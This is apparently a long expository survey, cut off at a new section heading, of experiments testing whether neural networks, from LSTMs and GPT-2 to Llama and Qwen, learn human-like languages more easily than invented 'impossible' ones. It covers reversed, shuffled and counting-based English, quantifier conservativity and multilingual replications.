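A responsive verb is veridical with statements if the statement that follows it has to be true. If Ann knows that Bo won, then Bo won. It is veridical with questions if it links the person to the true answer. If Ann knows who won, and it was Bo, then Ann knows that Bo won. *Be certain* is veridical with neither. Ann can be certain that Bo won when Bo lost, and certain about who won while having the wrong person in mind. A verb is veridically uniform if it is veridical with both statements and questions or with neither. The linguists Nadine Theiler, Floris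 Roelofsen and Maria Aloni proposed in 2018 that all responsive verbs are uniform.

In 2020 Steinert-Threlkeld invented two verbs that break this rule. *Knopinion* means "know" when a question follows and "be opinionated" when a statement follows. Someone who knopinions who won knows the winner, but someone who knopinions that Bo won may be wrong. *Wondows* means "be uncertain" with a question and "know" with a statement. He encoded these two and the real verbs *know* and *be certain* in possible-world semantics, which represents a person's beliefs as the set of situations they have not ruled out. Then he trained feed-forward networks to judge whether sentences with each verb were true.

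Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that, after the same amount of training, the networks were consistently more accurate on the two real verbs than on the two invented ones. Accuracy did not differ within either pair, which supports the hypothesis. *Know* is veridical and *be certain* is not, so the networks had no general preference for verbs that imply truth or for verbs that do not.

However, the invented verbs have another handicap. Each joins two unrelated meanings, so the network must learn separate rules for statements and questions, while *know* has closely related meanings with both. A verb that meant "be opinionated" with statements and "be uncertain" with questions would have the same handicap but still obey the universal, because it would be veridical with neither and therefore uniform. If networks found this verb as hard as *knopinion*, the difficulty would come from the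 mismatch between the two meanings, not from broken uniformity. With only four verbs, the experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also left out presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted, although other linguists have suggested restating the universal in terms of them.

### Conservativity

The best-known universal about quantifiers is also the one for which networks show no preference. A quantifier is conservative if only the members of A matter to it, so that we can ignore any members of B that lie outside A:

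Q(A, B) is true exactly when Q(A, A ∩ B) is true.

"Every dot is red" means the same as "Every dot is a red dot", and the same is true of *some*, *most* and *no*. The universal holds that every simple quantifier word has this property. It excludes an imaginary word *equi* for which "Equi students are at the park" would mean that the number of students equals the number of people at the park, because the truth of that sentence depends on people who are not students.

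*Only* seems to be a counterexample. "Only dots are red" is false if there is a red square, whereas "Only dots are red dots" is always true. Linguists who defend the universal usually reply that *only* is an adverb, so the universal does not cover it.

In the 2019 experiments, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik compared "not all", which is conservative, with "not only", which is not. They chose this pair because children had learned "not all" more easily in an earlier experiment. The networks learned the two equally fast, and the average difference was only a fifth of its standard deviation. They also compared "most" with an invented quantifier that is true when A has more members than B, and again found no significant difference.

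The researchers had expected this, and the encoding explains why. "Not all of the dots are red" is true if the scene contains at least one dot that is not red, coded 0 1 0 0. "Not only dots are red" is true if it contains at least one red thing that is not a dot, coded 0 0 1 0. Each task requires the network to detect whether one particular code appears. The program that generated the scenes used all four codes equally often, and the network's starting weights were random, so swapping the two codes would turn one task into the other. The networks therefore could not have shown a consistent preference, whatever their biases. The second comparison is nearly as uninformative, because both quantifiers require the network to compare the frequencies of two codes. "Most dots are red" is true when red dots outnumber other dots, and "There are more dots than red things" is true when non-red dots outnumber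 red things that are not dots.

A real test would need something that makes the learner treat the two sets differently. Children might get this from experience, since nearly every quantifier they hear is conservative. *Neural Networks and Quantifier Conservativity* (Mhasawade, Szabó and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea, working from an early version of the experiments. If a network learned mostly words for which red things that aren't dots are irrelevant, it might come to discount them in general. It would then learn a new conservative word sooner than a new non-conservative one.

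They defined ten quantifiers in five mirror-image pairs. In one pair, for example, one quantifier means "most dots are red" and the other means "most red things are dots". Both members of a pair follow the same rule with the two sets exchanged, so they are equally complex. In every experiment the network received 6,000 examples of each of four quantifiers, but only 750 each of "all", which is conservative, and "only", which is not. Across five experiments, the four frequent quantifiers went from all conservative to all non-conservative.

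The mix made no detectable difference. The researchers compared accuracy on "all" and "only" at 61 points during training in each experiment and found no significant gap at any of them. Because they ran 305 tests, they used a very strict significance threshold, which could have hidden a small effect. Final accuracy averaged 91.17% for "all" and 91.16% for "only", but these averages pool all five experiments, so an advantage for "all" in some could have cancelled an advantage for "only" in others. However, the learning curves for the two most extreme mixes also show no visible gap. The method could detect differences, since the networks learned "not all" significantly better than "most".

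Mhasawade and colleagues conclude that children's preference for conservative words does not simply reflect the words they hear. They suggest that it is innate or that it depends on something the experiment left out. Their result supports this only if children generalise from word to word as this network did, and they may not. The network received each word as a separate label, with nothing to mark the words as members of one class. But a child hears *every*, *some* and *most* in the same position in the sentence, and could therefore come to expect the same kind of meaning from all of them.

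Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik suggest that conservativity may not be a property of individual words. Several linguists have argued that the way grammar assembles the meaning of a sentence makes any quantifier behave conservatively, even one whose own meaning is not conservative. Others think quantifier words restrict attention to a set, with the noun picking out the set and the rest of the sentence describing its members one by one. On either view, we would not expect conservativity to make some words easier to learn than others. Human results fit reasonably well, since adults find "not only" harder than "not all" when the sentence marks the new word as a quantifier. Still, a hypothesis is harder to refute if its defenders can attribute failures to a different cause, and here the encoding would have produced a null result even if the hypothesis were true of conservativity.

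A better test would give the network the two sets in different roles. Mhasawade and colleagues propose adding the order of the two sets to the input. In related work on images, Ionut Sorodoc and colleagues found in 2018 that a network judging quantified statements about pictures performed better when it first picked out the objects that the noun describes before considering the rest of the sentence. They did not compare conservative with non-conservative words, but a network like theirs would at least be able to treat the two kinds differently.

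## English with shuffled, reversed or counting-based rules

Chomsky's claim in the *New York Times* essay was about whole languages, so testing it takes more than single words. The essay relied on the experiment from *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, in which Mitchell and Bowers (2020) trained LSTMs on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia and on three altered versions of the same text. To make each version, they picked a random point in every sentence, inserted a special symbol (shown below as #) and changed what came after it.

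- **Reversal.** The rest of the sentence ran backwards, so *The man whose dog barks likes apples* became *The man whose dog # apples likes barks*.
- **Repetition.** A random word appeared 23 times in a row, and then the sentence resumed.
- **New vocabulary.** A fixed random partner replaced every later word, which gave *The man whose dog # and copy Simpson*.

They then tested number agreement, the rule that gives *the dog barks* but *the dogs bark*. The network read a sentence up to the verb and was marked correct if it gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. In the altered versions, the symbol stood between the subject and the verb, so the network had to carry the subject's number from ordinary English into the altered part. The repetition test was especially tricky because the word that appeared 23 times was the wrong form of the verb, so the network had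 to count to know when the right form was due.

Accuracy was 79.3% on ordinary English, 79.3% with reversal, 75.6% with the new vocabulary and 73.2% with repetition, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the network had no bias towards the grammars found in human languages.

Mitchell and Bowers also looked at which weights mattered for each prediction. For a given verb, they calculated how the network's preference for the singular form would change if each weight changed slightly, and compared the results between predictions. A similarity of 1 means that two predictions depend on the weights in the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. An ordinary sentence and its reversed version typically scored about 0.7 on the same verb, while two unrelated ordinary sentences typically scored about 0. The network therefore seemed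 to have many local mechanisms for agreement rather than a general one, and it used much the same weights for natural and unnatural versions of a sentence. They acknowledge that the 0.7 is partly an artefact, because both predictions are for the same verb.

Chomsky's essay linked to the 2020 paper where it mentioned learning possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". The linguist Tim Hunter told Quanta Magazine that anyone who thinks people have a hardwired ability to learn certain things must also think they have a hardwired inability to learn others. A learner that handles backwards English as well as English shows no such inability, so it is easy to see why Chomsky cited the paper.

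The paper supports those words less well than the link suggests. Mitchell and Bowers measured accuracy only after 40 passes through the data, so they could not have detected slower learning. They averaged over a handful of training runs, and the standard error for the repetition version was 4.6 points, so a real drop of several points could easily have gone unnoticed. The altered languages also kept normal English before the symbol, including the subject that the verb had to agree with.

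### GPT-2 and the altered BabyLM corpus

Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small models, which have roughly 120 million weights, and tracked learning throughout. Training lasted 3,000 steps, or 10 to 12 passes through the BabyLM corpus. They altered whole sentences token by token. Because GPT-2's tokeniser splits *bookshelf* into *books*, *he* and *lf*, some of the altered sentences look stranger than the rules that produced them.

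The languages fall into three groups, each with its own control. The first group shuffles tokens, and the second reverses them and inserts a symbol at a random point. The third removes the ending from each third-person present-tense verb and puts a marker for singular (S) or plural later in the sentence.

Kallini and colleagues published their perplexities as curves, without a table of numbers. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on most of the same languages in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. The last column gives their perplexities, with the increase over the control.

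| Language | Rule | *He cleans his very messy bookshelf.* | Perplexity in Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | none | He cleans his very messy books he lf . | 23.2 |
| Random shuffle | a new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans | 42.7 (+84%) |
| Fixed shuffle | one random order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he | 36.8 (+58%) |
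| Local shuffle | the same reordering within every three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf | no figure |
| Even-odd | every other token, then the ones left out | He his messy he . cleans very books lf | 30.3 (+30%) |
| Reversal control | symbol only | He cleans his very messy books # he lf . | 21.0 |
| Partial reversal | tokens after the symbol run backwards | He cleans his very messy books # . lf he | 23.1 (+10%) |
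| Full reversal | the whole sentence runs backwards | . lf he # books messy very his cleans He | 21.2 (+1%) |
| Marker control | marker directly after the verb | He clean S his very messy books he lf . | 24.3 |
| Token counting | marker four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books S he lf . | 26.2 (+8%) |
| Word counting | marker four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books he lf S . | 32.1 (+33%) |

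In the 2024 study, the perplexity curves separated after about 500 training steps. Random shuffling was hardest, followed by the three fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles, which used groups of three, five and ten tokens and were easier with smaller groups. Among the shuffled languages, the even-odd language and the local shuffle in threes came closest to English, but English had the lowest perplexity throughout. The two reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the counting languages were so close to theirs that Kallini and colleagues called the differences "quite minimal".

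Two of these results don't match the later numbers. Kallini and colleagues found partial reversal slightly easier than full reversal, while Jia and colleagues found the opposite. The 33% for word counting is also hard to reconcile with the minimal difference in the other study. It amounts to 0.41 extra bits per token, which is a lot for a rule that affects only one marker per verb. The two teams may have calculated perplexity differently, so I would not rely on either figure for the counting languages. Both studies found that shuffling the whole sentence harms performance far more than reversal does.

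The networks had learned the fixed shuffles, since each one had a lower perplexity on its own shuffle than on the other two. Kallini and colleagues argue that a fixed shuffle may be even less feasible for people than a random one, because a speaker would have to follow a separate arbitrary rule for each sentence length. If so, these two languages have the opposite order of difficulty for GPT-2 and for people.

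GPT-2 normally receives a signal that encodes each token's position, which might help it count and learn fixed shuffles. Kallini and colleagues trained a second set of networks without this signal, and their main findings held.

### Looking at the marker itself

Perplexity is a coarse measure of how well a model learns rules that affect few tokens, so Kallini and colleagues ran a second experiment on the marker alone, using 10,000 test sentences. They compared the marker's surprisal at its correct position with the surprisal of the token that would have come next if the marker had been missing.

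Suppose a network that has read *He clean* in the control language gives the marker S a probability of 1/2 and the next word, *his*, a probability of 1/1,024. The surprisals are then 1 bit and 10 bits. The 9-bit gap measures how strongly the network predicts a marker at that point. A network that had not learned the rule would have a small or negative gap.

The control language had the lowest marker surprisal and the largest gap throughout training. Token counting came next and word counting last. All three networks learned to predict the marker in roughly the right place, so GPT-2 can learn a counting rule, though less well than a rule that puts the marker next to the verb.

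The order of the two counting languages reflects how GPT-2 processes text. Its basic units are tokens, so "four tokens later" always means four steps, while "four words later" can mean four or more, and means six in the bookshelf sentence. A person would find the token rule stranger, since it can put a verb ending in the middle of *bookshelf*. Kallini and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to rely on tokens as language models do, and that researchers need to control for this difference before generalising.

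### How the network tracks number

In the third experiment, Kallini and colleagues tested how the networks produce the right marker. They used interchange interventions, which replace part of a network's internal activity on one input with its activity on another. For example, they took a sentence with a singular subject and the same sentence with a plural one, both cut off just before the marker. They ran the network on the plural version and saved its activity at one layer and one token position. They then inserted this activity into the run on the singular version and checked whether the plural marker became more probable than the singular one. If it did, the inserted activity carried the information about number.

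In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the swap worked at the subject's position up to about the third layer, and at the last token before the marker in later layers. So the network stores the number with the subject, then copies it to the position where it predicts the marker. The pattern was the same in all three languages, but the control network reached nearly 100% success earlier, by about step 1,500.

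Kallini and colleagues describe this as a natural solution to an unnatural pattern. But the experiment compares the singular marker with the plural one at a point where a marker is due, so it shows how the network handles agreement, not how it determines that four words have passed. The counting is the part that is supposed to be impossible for people.

Of the three experiments, this one is closest to what Mitchell and Bowers measured, and the two studies nearly agree. The networks cope with choosing between singular and plural in the strange languages. The strange languages mostly affect how fast the networks learn and how well they predict everything else. The type of network may also matter. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* reports that GPT-2 did worse on reversed English, while LSTMs showed little difference between languages. It also tested a rule that placed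 the negation according to whether a sentence had an odd or even number of words. GPT-2 did clearly worse on this language than on English when the data were simple generated sentences, but almost as well on the BabyLM corpus. These results are only suggestive, because each condition was run only once.

### Are the hard languages just more complex?

Futrell and Mahowald, co-authors of the 2024 study, cited it in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026) as evidence that transformers have biases aligned with human language. Bowers and Mitchell responded in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. By their count, only two of the altered languages were really harder than English, and several were learned almost as easily, including the partial reversal that Bowers and Mitchell had devised themselves. Of the two hard ones,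 the random shuffle has no structure to learn, and *Large language models are not about natural language* denies that it is a language at all. The fixed shuffle has structure, but it is a different random language for every sentence length, and it is unsurprising that many languages are harder to learn than one.

They add a general argument from the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning, which state that a learner that does well on one type of data must do badly on others. Every network is therefore bound to fail on some strange language. On their view, only success on an impossible language is informative, because it shows that the network lacks the human bias.

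Futrell and Mahowald reply that this misdescribes the study, because every altered language was harder than English. The controls did have the lowest perplexity in all three groups, but Bowers and Mitchell are right about the size of the differences. Full reversal raised perplexity by only 1% in Jia and colleagues' experiments, and it is a stretch to say that a network struggles with a language on that basis.

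I think the even-odd language is the most useful case here, though the count of two leaves it out. It isn't random, since anyone can restore the original sentence, and its rule takes one line to write down, much like the rule for reversal. Yet Jia and colleagues found that it raised perplexity by 30%. Calling it "more complex" than reversed English requires a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on how hard it is for the network to learn, and Bowers and Mitchell don't offer one.

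Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 favours languages in which words that predict each other stand close together. In the bookshelf sentence, the even-odd rule moves the adjacent words *very* and *messy* four places apart, while reversal leaves them side by side. This explanation fits the ranking of the shuffled languages well. If it is correct, the bias concerns distance and has little to do with grammar as Chomsky understands it.

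The "no free lunch" theorems guarantee that a network will fail on some data. The experiments test whether networks learn English better than altered versions of it, and the theorems don't imply that they will.

Some of the altered languages that GPT-2 learns easily may not be impossible for humans. Fully reversed English keeps every phrase in one piece and puts objects before verbs and prepositions after nouns, as Japanese does. Kallini and colleagues grant that its sentence structure may look plausible, but say that reversal disrupts things like the relation between a pronoun and the noun it refers to. GPT-2's ease in learning it is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the limits on human language. Partial reversal supports the critics better, because it cuts through phrases at an arbitrary point and still adds little difficulty for the network. The critics' case looks stronger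 in languages other than English, where Ziv and colleagues found that GPT-2 mostly learned the altered versions as easily as the originals.

### Backward neuroscience

In another reversal experiment that critics often cite, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*) trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on 20 years of neuroscience publications, about 1.3 billion tokens. They trained matching models on the same text with every character in reverse order, which reversed the spelling of words as well as their order.

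Luo and colleagues tested the models on BrainBench, which pairs 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with versions in which neuroscientists had changed the result. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Models trained on backward text were slightly, but not significantly, more accurate than those trained on forward text, and the largest models of both kinds outperformed the human experts. Luo and colleagues conclude that transformers are general pattern learners and that their success with language is poor evidence of human-like mechanisms.

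*Large language models are not about natural language* cites this as a finding that models do not distinguish normal from reversed text. But at all three sizes the backward models had significantly higher perplexity, which is the measure Kallini and colleagues base their case on. Item difficulty for the backward models also correlated less with item difficulty for people (0.05 on average, against 0.13 for the forward models), although both correlations are very low.

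The higher perplexity also needs careful interpretation, because Luo and colleagues trained a separate tokeniser on the backward text, which can shift perplexity by itself. They suggest that this tokeniser produced more tokens related to neuroscience, which might have helped on BrainBench. With only three model sizes, their comparison of accuracy had little power to detect a difference. The experiment shows that a model can use backward text to pick out the right result, but not that forward and backward text are equally easy to learn.

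### Counting needs a matched rival

Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, objects to the design of the counting languages, and I find this the more damaging of the two objections. The argument starts from a property of human grammar that linguists find striking. Words that depend on each other often stand apart, and the rules that connect them refer to phrases, never to a number of words. English speakers turn *The dog will bark* into a question by moving the third word to the front. The word that moves is the sixth in *The dog in the corner will bark* and the eighth in *The dog that will chase the cat will bark*. No rule about the nth word covers all three sentences, but a rule about phrases does, because the word that moves is always the auxiliary of the main clause.

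The 2024 study compared a language that puts a marker four words after the verb with a control that puts it right next to the verb. This doesn't isolate whether a network finds it harder to link distant words by counting than by phrase structure, because the two languages differ in distance as well as counting. The rest of the grammar, including the phrase-based rules for questions and agreement, is the same in both, but the control has no rule for placing the marker at a distance. GPT-2 may do worse on word counting simply because it has an extra rule to learn.

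Hunter suggests a fairer test, which would compare the counting language with a new language in which the marker comes at the end of the verb's object.

| Four words after the verb | After the object |
|---|---|
| She paint her very old fence S | She paint her very old fence S |
| She paint the fence with care S | She paint the fence S with care |
| She paint it with a small S brush | She paint it S with a small brush |
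| She paint the fence that is S old | She paint the fence that is old S |

Both languages now separate the marker from the verb, but the marker's position depends on phrases only in the right-hand one. If GPT-2 learned the right-hand language more easily, it would show a learning bias that linguists regard as distinctively human.

This language is hard to build because it requires deciding what counts as an object in *look up the number* or *behave well*, and leaving out sentences where the verb has no object. Hunter also describes a second option, which keeps the 2024 control but has the counting language put the marker four words after the end of the subject. In both this comparison and the original, the marker always follows a verb in the control but can follow any type of word in the counting language, and this alone might make the control more predictable.

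As far as I can see, a researcher would need to match two more things. One is the marker's average distance from the verb. In the four examples above, the phrase-based marker is four, two, one and five words from the verb, an average of three, which is closer than the counting marker. The researcher would have to choose sentences that make the two averages equal.

To be fair, the surprisal test would also need to measure the whole sentence, because surprisal at the marker alone would favour the counting language. A perfect learner of that language always knows when the marker is due. After *She paint the fence*, however, even a perfect learner of the phrase-based language cannot tell whether the object is complete or *that is old* will follow, so the marker is bound to be somewhat surprising.

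Hunter does not predict the result of such a test. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) also notes that the critique does not settle whether models treat the two kinds of rule differently.

Kallini and Potts addressed this point in December 2025. They accept that phrase structure belongs in the discussion, and they treat Hunter's language pairs as new material to test, asking which models, if any, would show the asymmetry. They describe the results in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* as more mixed than their own, and grant that language models differ from people in their input, their output and how they learn. They still see language models as a tool for investigating which languages are possible, and consider cases where a model differs from people as useful as cases where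 it matches them.

Kallini and Potts propose changing the networks in response to the mismatches. Many current models have effectively perfect memory over long stretches of text, which people do not. They suggest reducing it to see whether a network with a shorter memory separates possible from impossible languages more sharply. This would also replace a vague comparison between networks and people with the specific hypothesis that limited memory is part of what makes some languages unlearnable for us.

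## Tests in other languages and in larger models

The experiments on shuffled, reversed and counting-based rules altered only English, and nearly all of them used small networks. GPT-2's preference for human-like languages might be limited to English, and larger networks might not show it. Two teams have repeated the comparison across languages, with conflicting results, and a third has tested models more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small.

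### Twelve languages with the same content

Yang and colleagues started from about a million sentences available in all twelve of their languages, so every network was trained on the same content. Nine of the languages are Indo-European, including English, Italian and Russian, and the other three are Turkish, Arabic and Chinese. The team first checked that ten million words were enough. With that much English, the shuffled versions had the same order of difficulty as in the study by Kallini and colleagues, which used ten times as much text.

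For each language, the researchers trained GPT-2 on the original text and on nine altered versions. Four versions reordered tokens within windows of two, three, five or ten tokens. Three shuffled each sentence into a fixed order determined by its length. The other two used the even-odd rule and full reversal. Anyone who knew the rule behind a version could recover the original text.

In eleven of the twelve languages, the original had a lower average perplexity than all its altered versions at all twelve checkpoints. In Italian, the version with neighbouring tokens swapped had a slightly lower perplexity than the original, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

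Some of the gaps faded as training went on. At the last checkpoint, reversed text was significantly harder than the original in seven languages, but not in Arabic, English, French, Italian or Portuguese. In French and Italian, none of the altered versions was significantly harder, not even the fixed shuffles. This is only weak evidence that the altered versions were as easy as the originals, because each test compares three training runs with three others, and one erratic run can make a large gap statistically insignificant. In Romanian, for example, nearly all the gaps were significant after 600 steps, lost significance after 700 and mostly regained it after 800.

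Both sides of the debate cite this experiment. Kallini and Potts list it among the studies that agree with their own. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell point to the altered languages that GPT-2 learned easily, and repeat their objection that a fixed shuffle is many languages. But the even-odd rule is the same for sentences of every length, and in seven of the twelve languages, the version altered by this rule was still significantly harder than the original at the end of training.

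Yang and colleagues then pooled all the languages to see whether perplexity could separate the real ones from the altered ones, and found that it did so only partly. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had a higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three. A simple classifier that sorted languages into real and altered by perplexity reached a macro F1 score of 0.75. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and the macro version averages the scores for the two groups. There were nine altered languages for every real one, so a classifier that labelled everything "altered" would score about 0.47.

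It is unclear whether a human-like learner should pass this test when perplexity is the measure. The Arabic tokeniser produced 2.19 tokens per word and the English one 1.45. Across eleven languages, perplexity tended to be higher when there were more tokens per word (correlation 0.56, p = 0.08). Some of the difference in perplexity between Arabic and English may therefore come from the tokenisers.

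### Nine languages from Wikipedia

Ziv and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages. Five of these (English, French, German, Italian and Russian) also appear in the twelve-language study, and the others are Danish, Finnish, Greek and Hebrew. They made six altered versions of each:

- a fixed shuffle
- a swap of each pair of neighbouring words
- a swap of the first and third words only
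- full reversal
- reversal from a random marker onwards
- a marker placed three words after each verb

The original had the lower learning curve in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.89). If GPT-2 preferred human languages, the original should have had the lower curve in well over half. In most cases, the two curves almost coincided.

The original's 28 wins were spread very unevenly across the rules. It won in eight of nine languages against the swap of neighbouring words, but in only two against full reversal and two against the swap of the first and third words. It won 16 of the 27 comparisons with the other three rules.

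Two of the rules are poor tests of a human-like bias. Swapping the first and third words changes only two words per sentence, and fully reversed English may be close to a possible language. Without these two rules, the original won 24 of 36 comparisons, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. Dropping rules after seeing their results biases this calculation somewhat in GPT-2's favor, but it still suggests that the total depends heavily on the choice of rules.

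Ziv and colleagues also looked for a boundary between all the real languages and all the altered ones. They accepted that factors other than learning shape languages, so they tested whether perplexity varied more between versions of one language than between languages, rather than requiring every real language to be easier than every altered one. It varied much less between versions. Russian and Italian, for example, were harder in every version than any version of the other seven languages.

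This agrees with the pooled result of Yang and colleagues, but it is weak evidence about whether GPT-2 prefers a language to its own altered versions. Suppose the perplexity were 20 for real Danish and 22 for altered Danish, and 60 for real Russian and 66 for altered Russian. Altering either language would raise perplexity by 10 percent, but perplexity would differ far more between the two languages than between the versions of either one. The evidence against a preference therefore comes from the 54 paired comparisons.

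### Why the two studies might disagree

| | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | About 10 million words of translated sentences (subtitles, talks, web pages, the Bible) | 90 million tokens per language from Wikipedia, not translations |
| Tokeniser | Existing tokeniser for each language, which splits rarer words into pieces | Whole words separated at spaces, 50,257 entries |
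| Altered versions | Four local shuffles, three fixed shuffles, even-odd, full reversal | Fixed shuffle, neighbour swap, first-third swap, full and partial reversal, marker after the verb |
| Training | 1,200 steps with warm-up, three seeds | 3,000 steps without warm-up, apparently one run each |
| Criterion | Lower average perplexity at each checkpoint; a classifier for the pooled languages | Average gap between learning curves; variation within and between languages |
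| Result | Original easier in nearly every comparison, though often not significantly by the end | Original easier in 28 of 54 comparisons |

Neither team reran the other's design, so any explanation of why their results differ is inference. The disagreement is smaller than the totals suggest. Both studies found the original easier to learn than the version with swapped neighbours in nearly every language (eleven of twelve in one study, eight of nine in the other). They disagree mainly about full reversal, and apparently about the fixed shuffles too.

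The tokenisers could explain part of the disagreement over shuffles. Yang and colleagues shuffled tokens, while Ziv and colleagues shuffled whole words, which Mayer Martins and colleagues found does less damage. A list of 50,257 whole words also cannot cover all the forms of a language like Finnish, and such a tokeniser usually replaces the missing words with one "unknown" symbol. The more often that symbol appears, the less information the text contains about word order. But the tokenisers don't explain the disagreement over reversal, because both teams reversed the order of whole words.

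The amount of training text probably matters too. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) reports that transformers trained on little text did better on languages that, like Japanese, tend to put modifiers before the words they modify. With more text, this advantage vanished and English-like languages became the easiest. But the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation here, because Kallini and colleagues used about as much text as Ziv and colleagues, and the same number of training steps, and still found large gaps for shuffled English.

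Training without warm-up may also have affected the results, because it can leave a transformer in a poor state from which it learns slowly. A network that had learned little more than which words are common would do equally well on a language and its shuffled version, since both contain the same words. The networks of Ziv and colleagues must have learned something about order, because swapping neighbouring words made them perform worse in eight languages, but they may have learned less than they could have.

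Ziv and colleagues seem to have trained each model only once. They report about 81 hours of computing at roughly one hour per model, and six altered versions and three controls in each of nine languages make 81 models. When two curves almost coincide, the random seed can decide which is lower, and this would push the count towards half. The seed would not explain why the gaps between the curves were so small.

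### Models with billions of weights

Both teams used only GPT-2 small and acknowledge that larger models might behave differently. Jia and colleagues tested this on English with two families of models released in 2024, Llama 3.2 from Meta and Qwen2.5 from Alibaba. They trained models of up to 14 billion weights on altered versions of the ten-million-word BabyLM corpus. The table gives the percentage by which each altered language raised perplexity over its control.

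| Altered language | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 1 billion | Llama 3 billion | Qwen 0.5 billion | Qwen 7 billion | Qwen 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.4 | 39.3 |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3 | 39.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 17.0 |
| Even-odd | 30.3 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| Word counting | 32.9 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Partial reversal | 9.9 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
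| Token counting | 8.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Full reversal | 1.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models learn impossible languages almost as well as natural ones, as Chomsky claimed. The gap for fixed shuffles fell from 58% to 17%, and the gap for word counting almost disappeared. Llama did very slightly better on fully reversed English than on its control.

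The gap for the random shuffle, by contrast, grows with model size within each family. We would expect this of any learner, because a better model predicts ordinary English more accurately but cannot remove the uncertainty that a random order adds.

There is also a mathematical reason why full reversal might make a language so little harder to learn. The probability of *the dog barks* is the probability of *the*, times that of *dog* after *the*, times that of *barks* after *the dog*. The product is the same if we start from the end, with *barks*, then *dog* given *barks*, then *the* given both. A perfect learner would therefore reach the same perplexity in either direction. The same holds for any rearrangement that a reader can undo, so a gap in perplexity between these languages reflects the limits of the learner. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that trained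 models depart from this equality. But forward and backward models both attended closely to neighbouring tokens, and they resembled each other internally more than either resembled a model trained on rearranged tokens.

Most of the drop from 58% in the gap on fixed shuffles comes from switching to a different family of models, so size alone does not explain the pattern in the table. The smallest Qwen model has a sixth as many weights as the larger Llama model but a much smaller gap. Qwen's gap stays at about 22% between 0.5 and 7 billion weights and falls only at 14 billion.

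The comparison between models also depends on how the gap is measured. On ordinary English, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.2 and the largest Qwen model 2.5, so Qwen had far less surprisal. The fixed shuffle added 0.66 bits per token for GPT-2 and 0.23 for Qwen, about a third as much. Relative to surprisal on ordinary English, those are increases of 15% and 17%, so Qwen did no better by that measure.

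### Size or earlier reading?

The larger problem is that the Llama and Qwen models had already learned English. Jia and colleagues describe their method as fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model. They list 9 trillion tokens of earlier training for Llama and 18 trillion for Qwen, hundreds of thousands of times the size of the altered corpus. They don't state whether their GPT-2 started from random weights.

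A model trained on trillions of tokens has already learned what English words mean and which ones go together, so to learn reversed English it mainly has to learn the reversal. Similarly, if an English-speaking adult learned to read backwards, that would not show that a child could acquire backward English as a first language. The question about learning biases concerns learners that have no language yet.

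This earlier training could widen or narrow the gap. It helps with the altered language, because the model can reuse its vocabulary and its knowledge of the world. It also helps with ordinary English, which the model hardly needs to learn, and this could make the altered version look harder than it is. The training data of multilingual models may also include some of the "impossible" patterns, a concern that *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* raises about its own models. So the experiment can show how well a model that knows English adapts to an altered version of it, but not whether a large untrained network would have a weaker preference for human-like languages than a small one.

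Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, come closer to separating the two. They trained Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on English web text and on altered versions of it. In one condition the model started from random weights, so it was large but had no prior training. Shuffled English was still harder to learn than ordinary English, which suggests that this difference persists in untrained networks at nearly ten times GPT-2's size.

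The word-counting language appeared easier to learn than ordinary English. Mita and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's ability to link distant words, but they seem to have compared it with English that had no markers. A network that has learned the rule can easily predict each marker, which lowers its average loss, so the result may be an artefact.

In other conditions, Mita and colleagues trained the model for 500 steps on strings of symbols without any words, then for 25,000 steps on English. After initial training on interleaved pairs of brackets, the model learned reversed English about as easily as ordinary English. When the initial strings instead imitated phrase structure, with elements moving consistently to the left, reversed English was clearly harder to learn. This short initial training therefore changed the result for reversed English, one of the languages on which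 the other studies disagree, and training on trillions of tokens of real text could change it far more.

A smaller comparison suggests that increasing a model's size might weaken its preference for human-like word order without removing it. In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026), models with 52, 110 and 350 million weights all had lower perplexity on sentences whose noun phrases followed a human-like order. Perplexity on the other sentences was 10%, 9% and 6% higher, respectively. Overall perplexity did not improve with size, so better prediction in general does not explain the larger models' weaker preference.

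## Common, rare and unattested word orders

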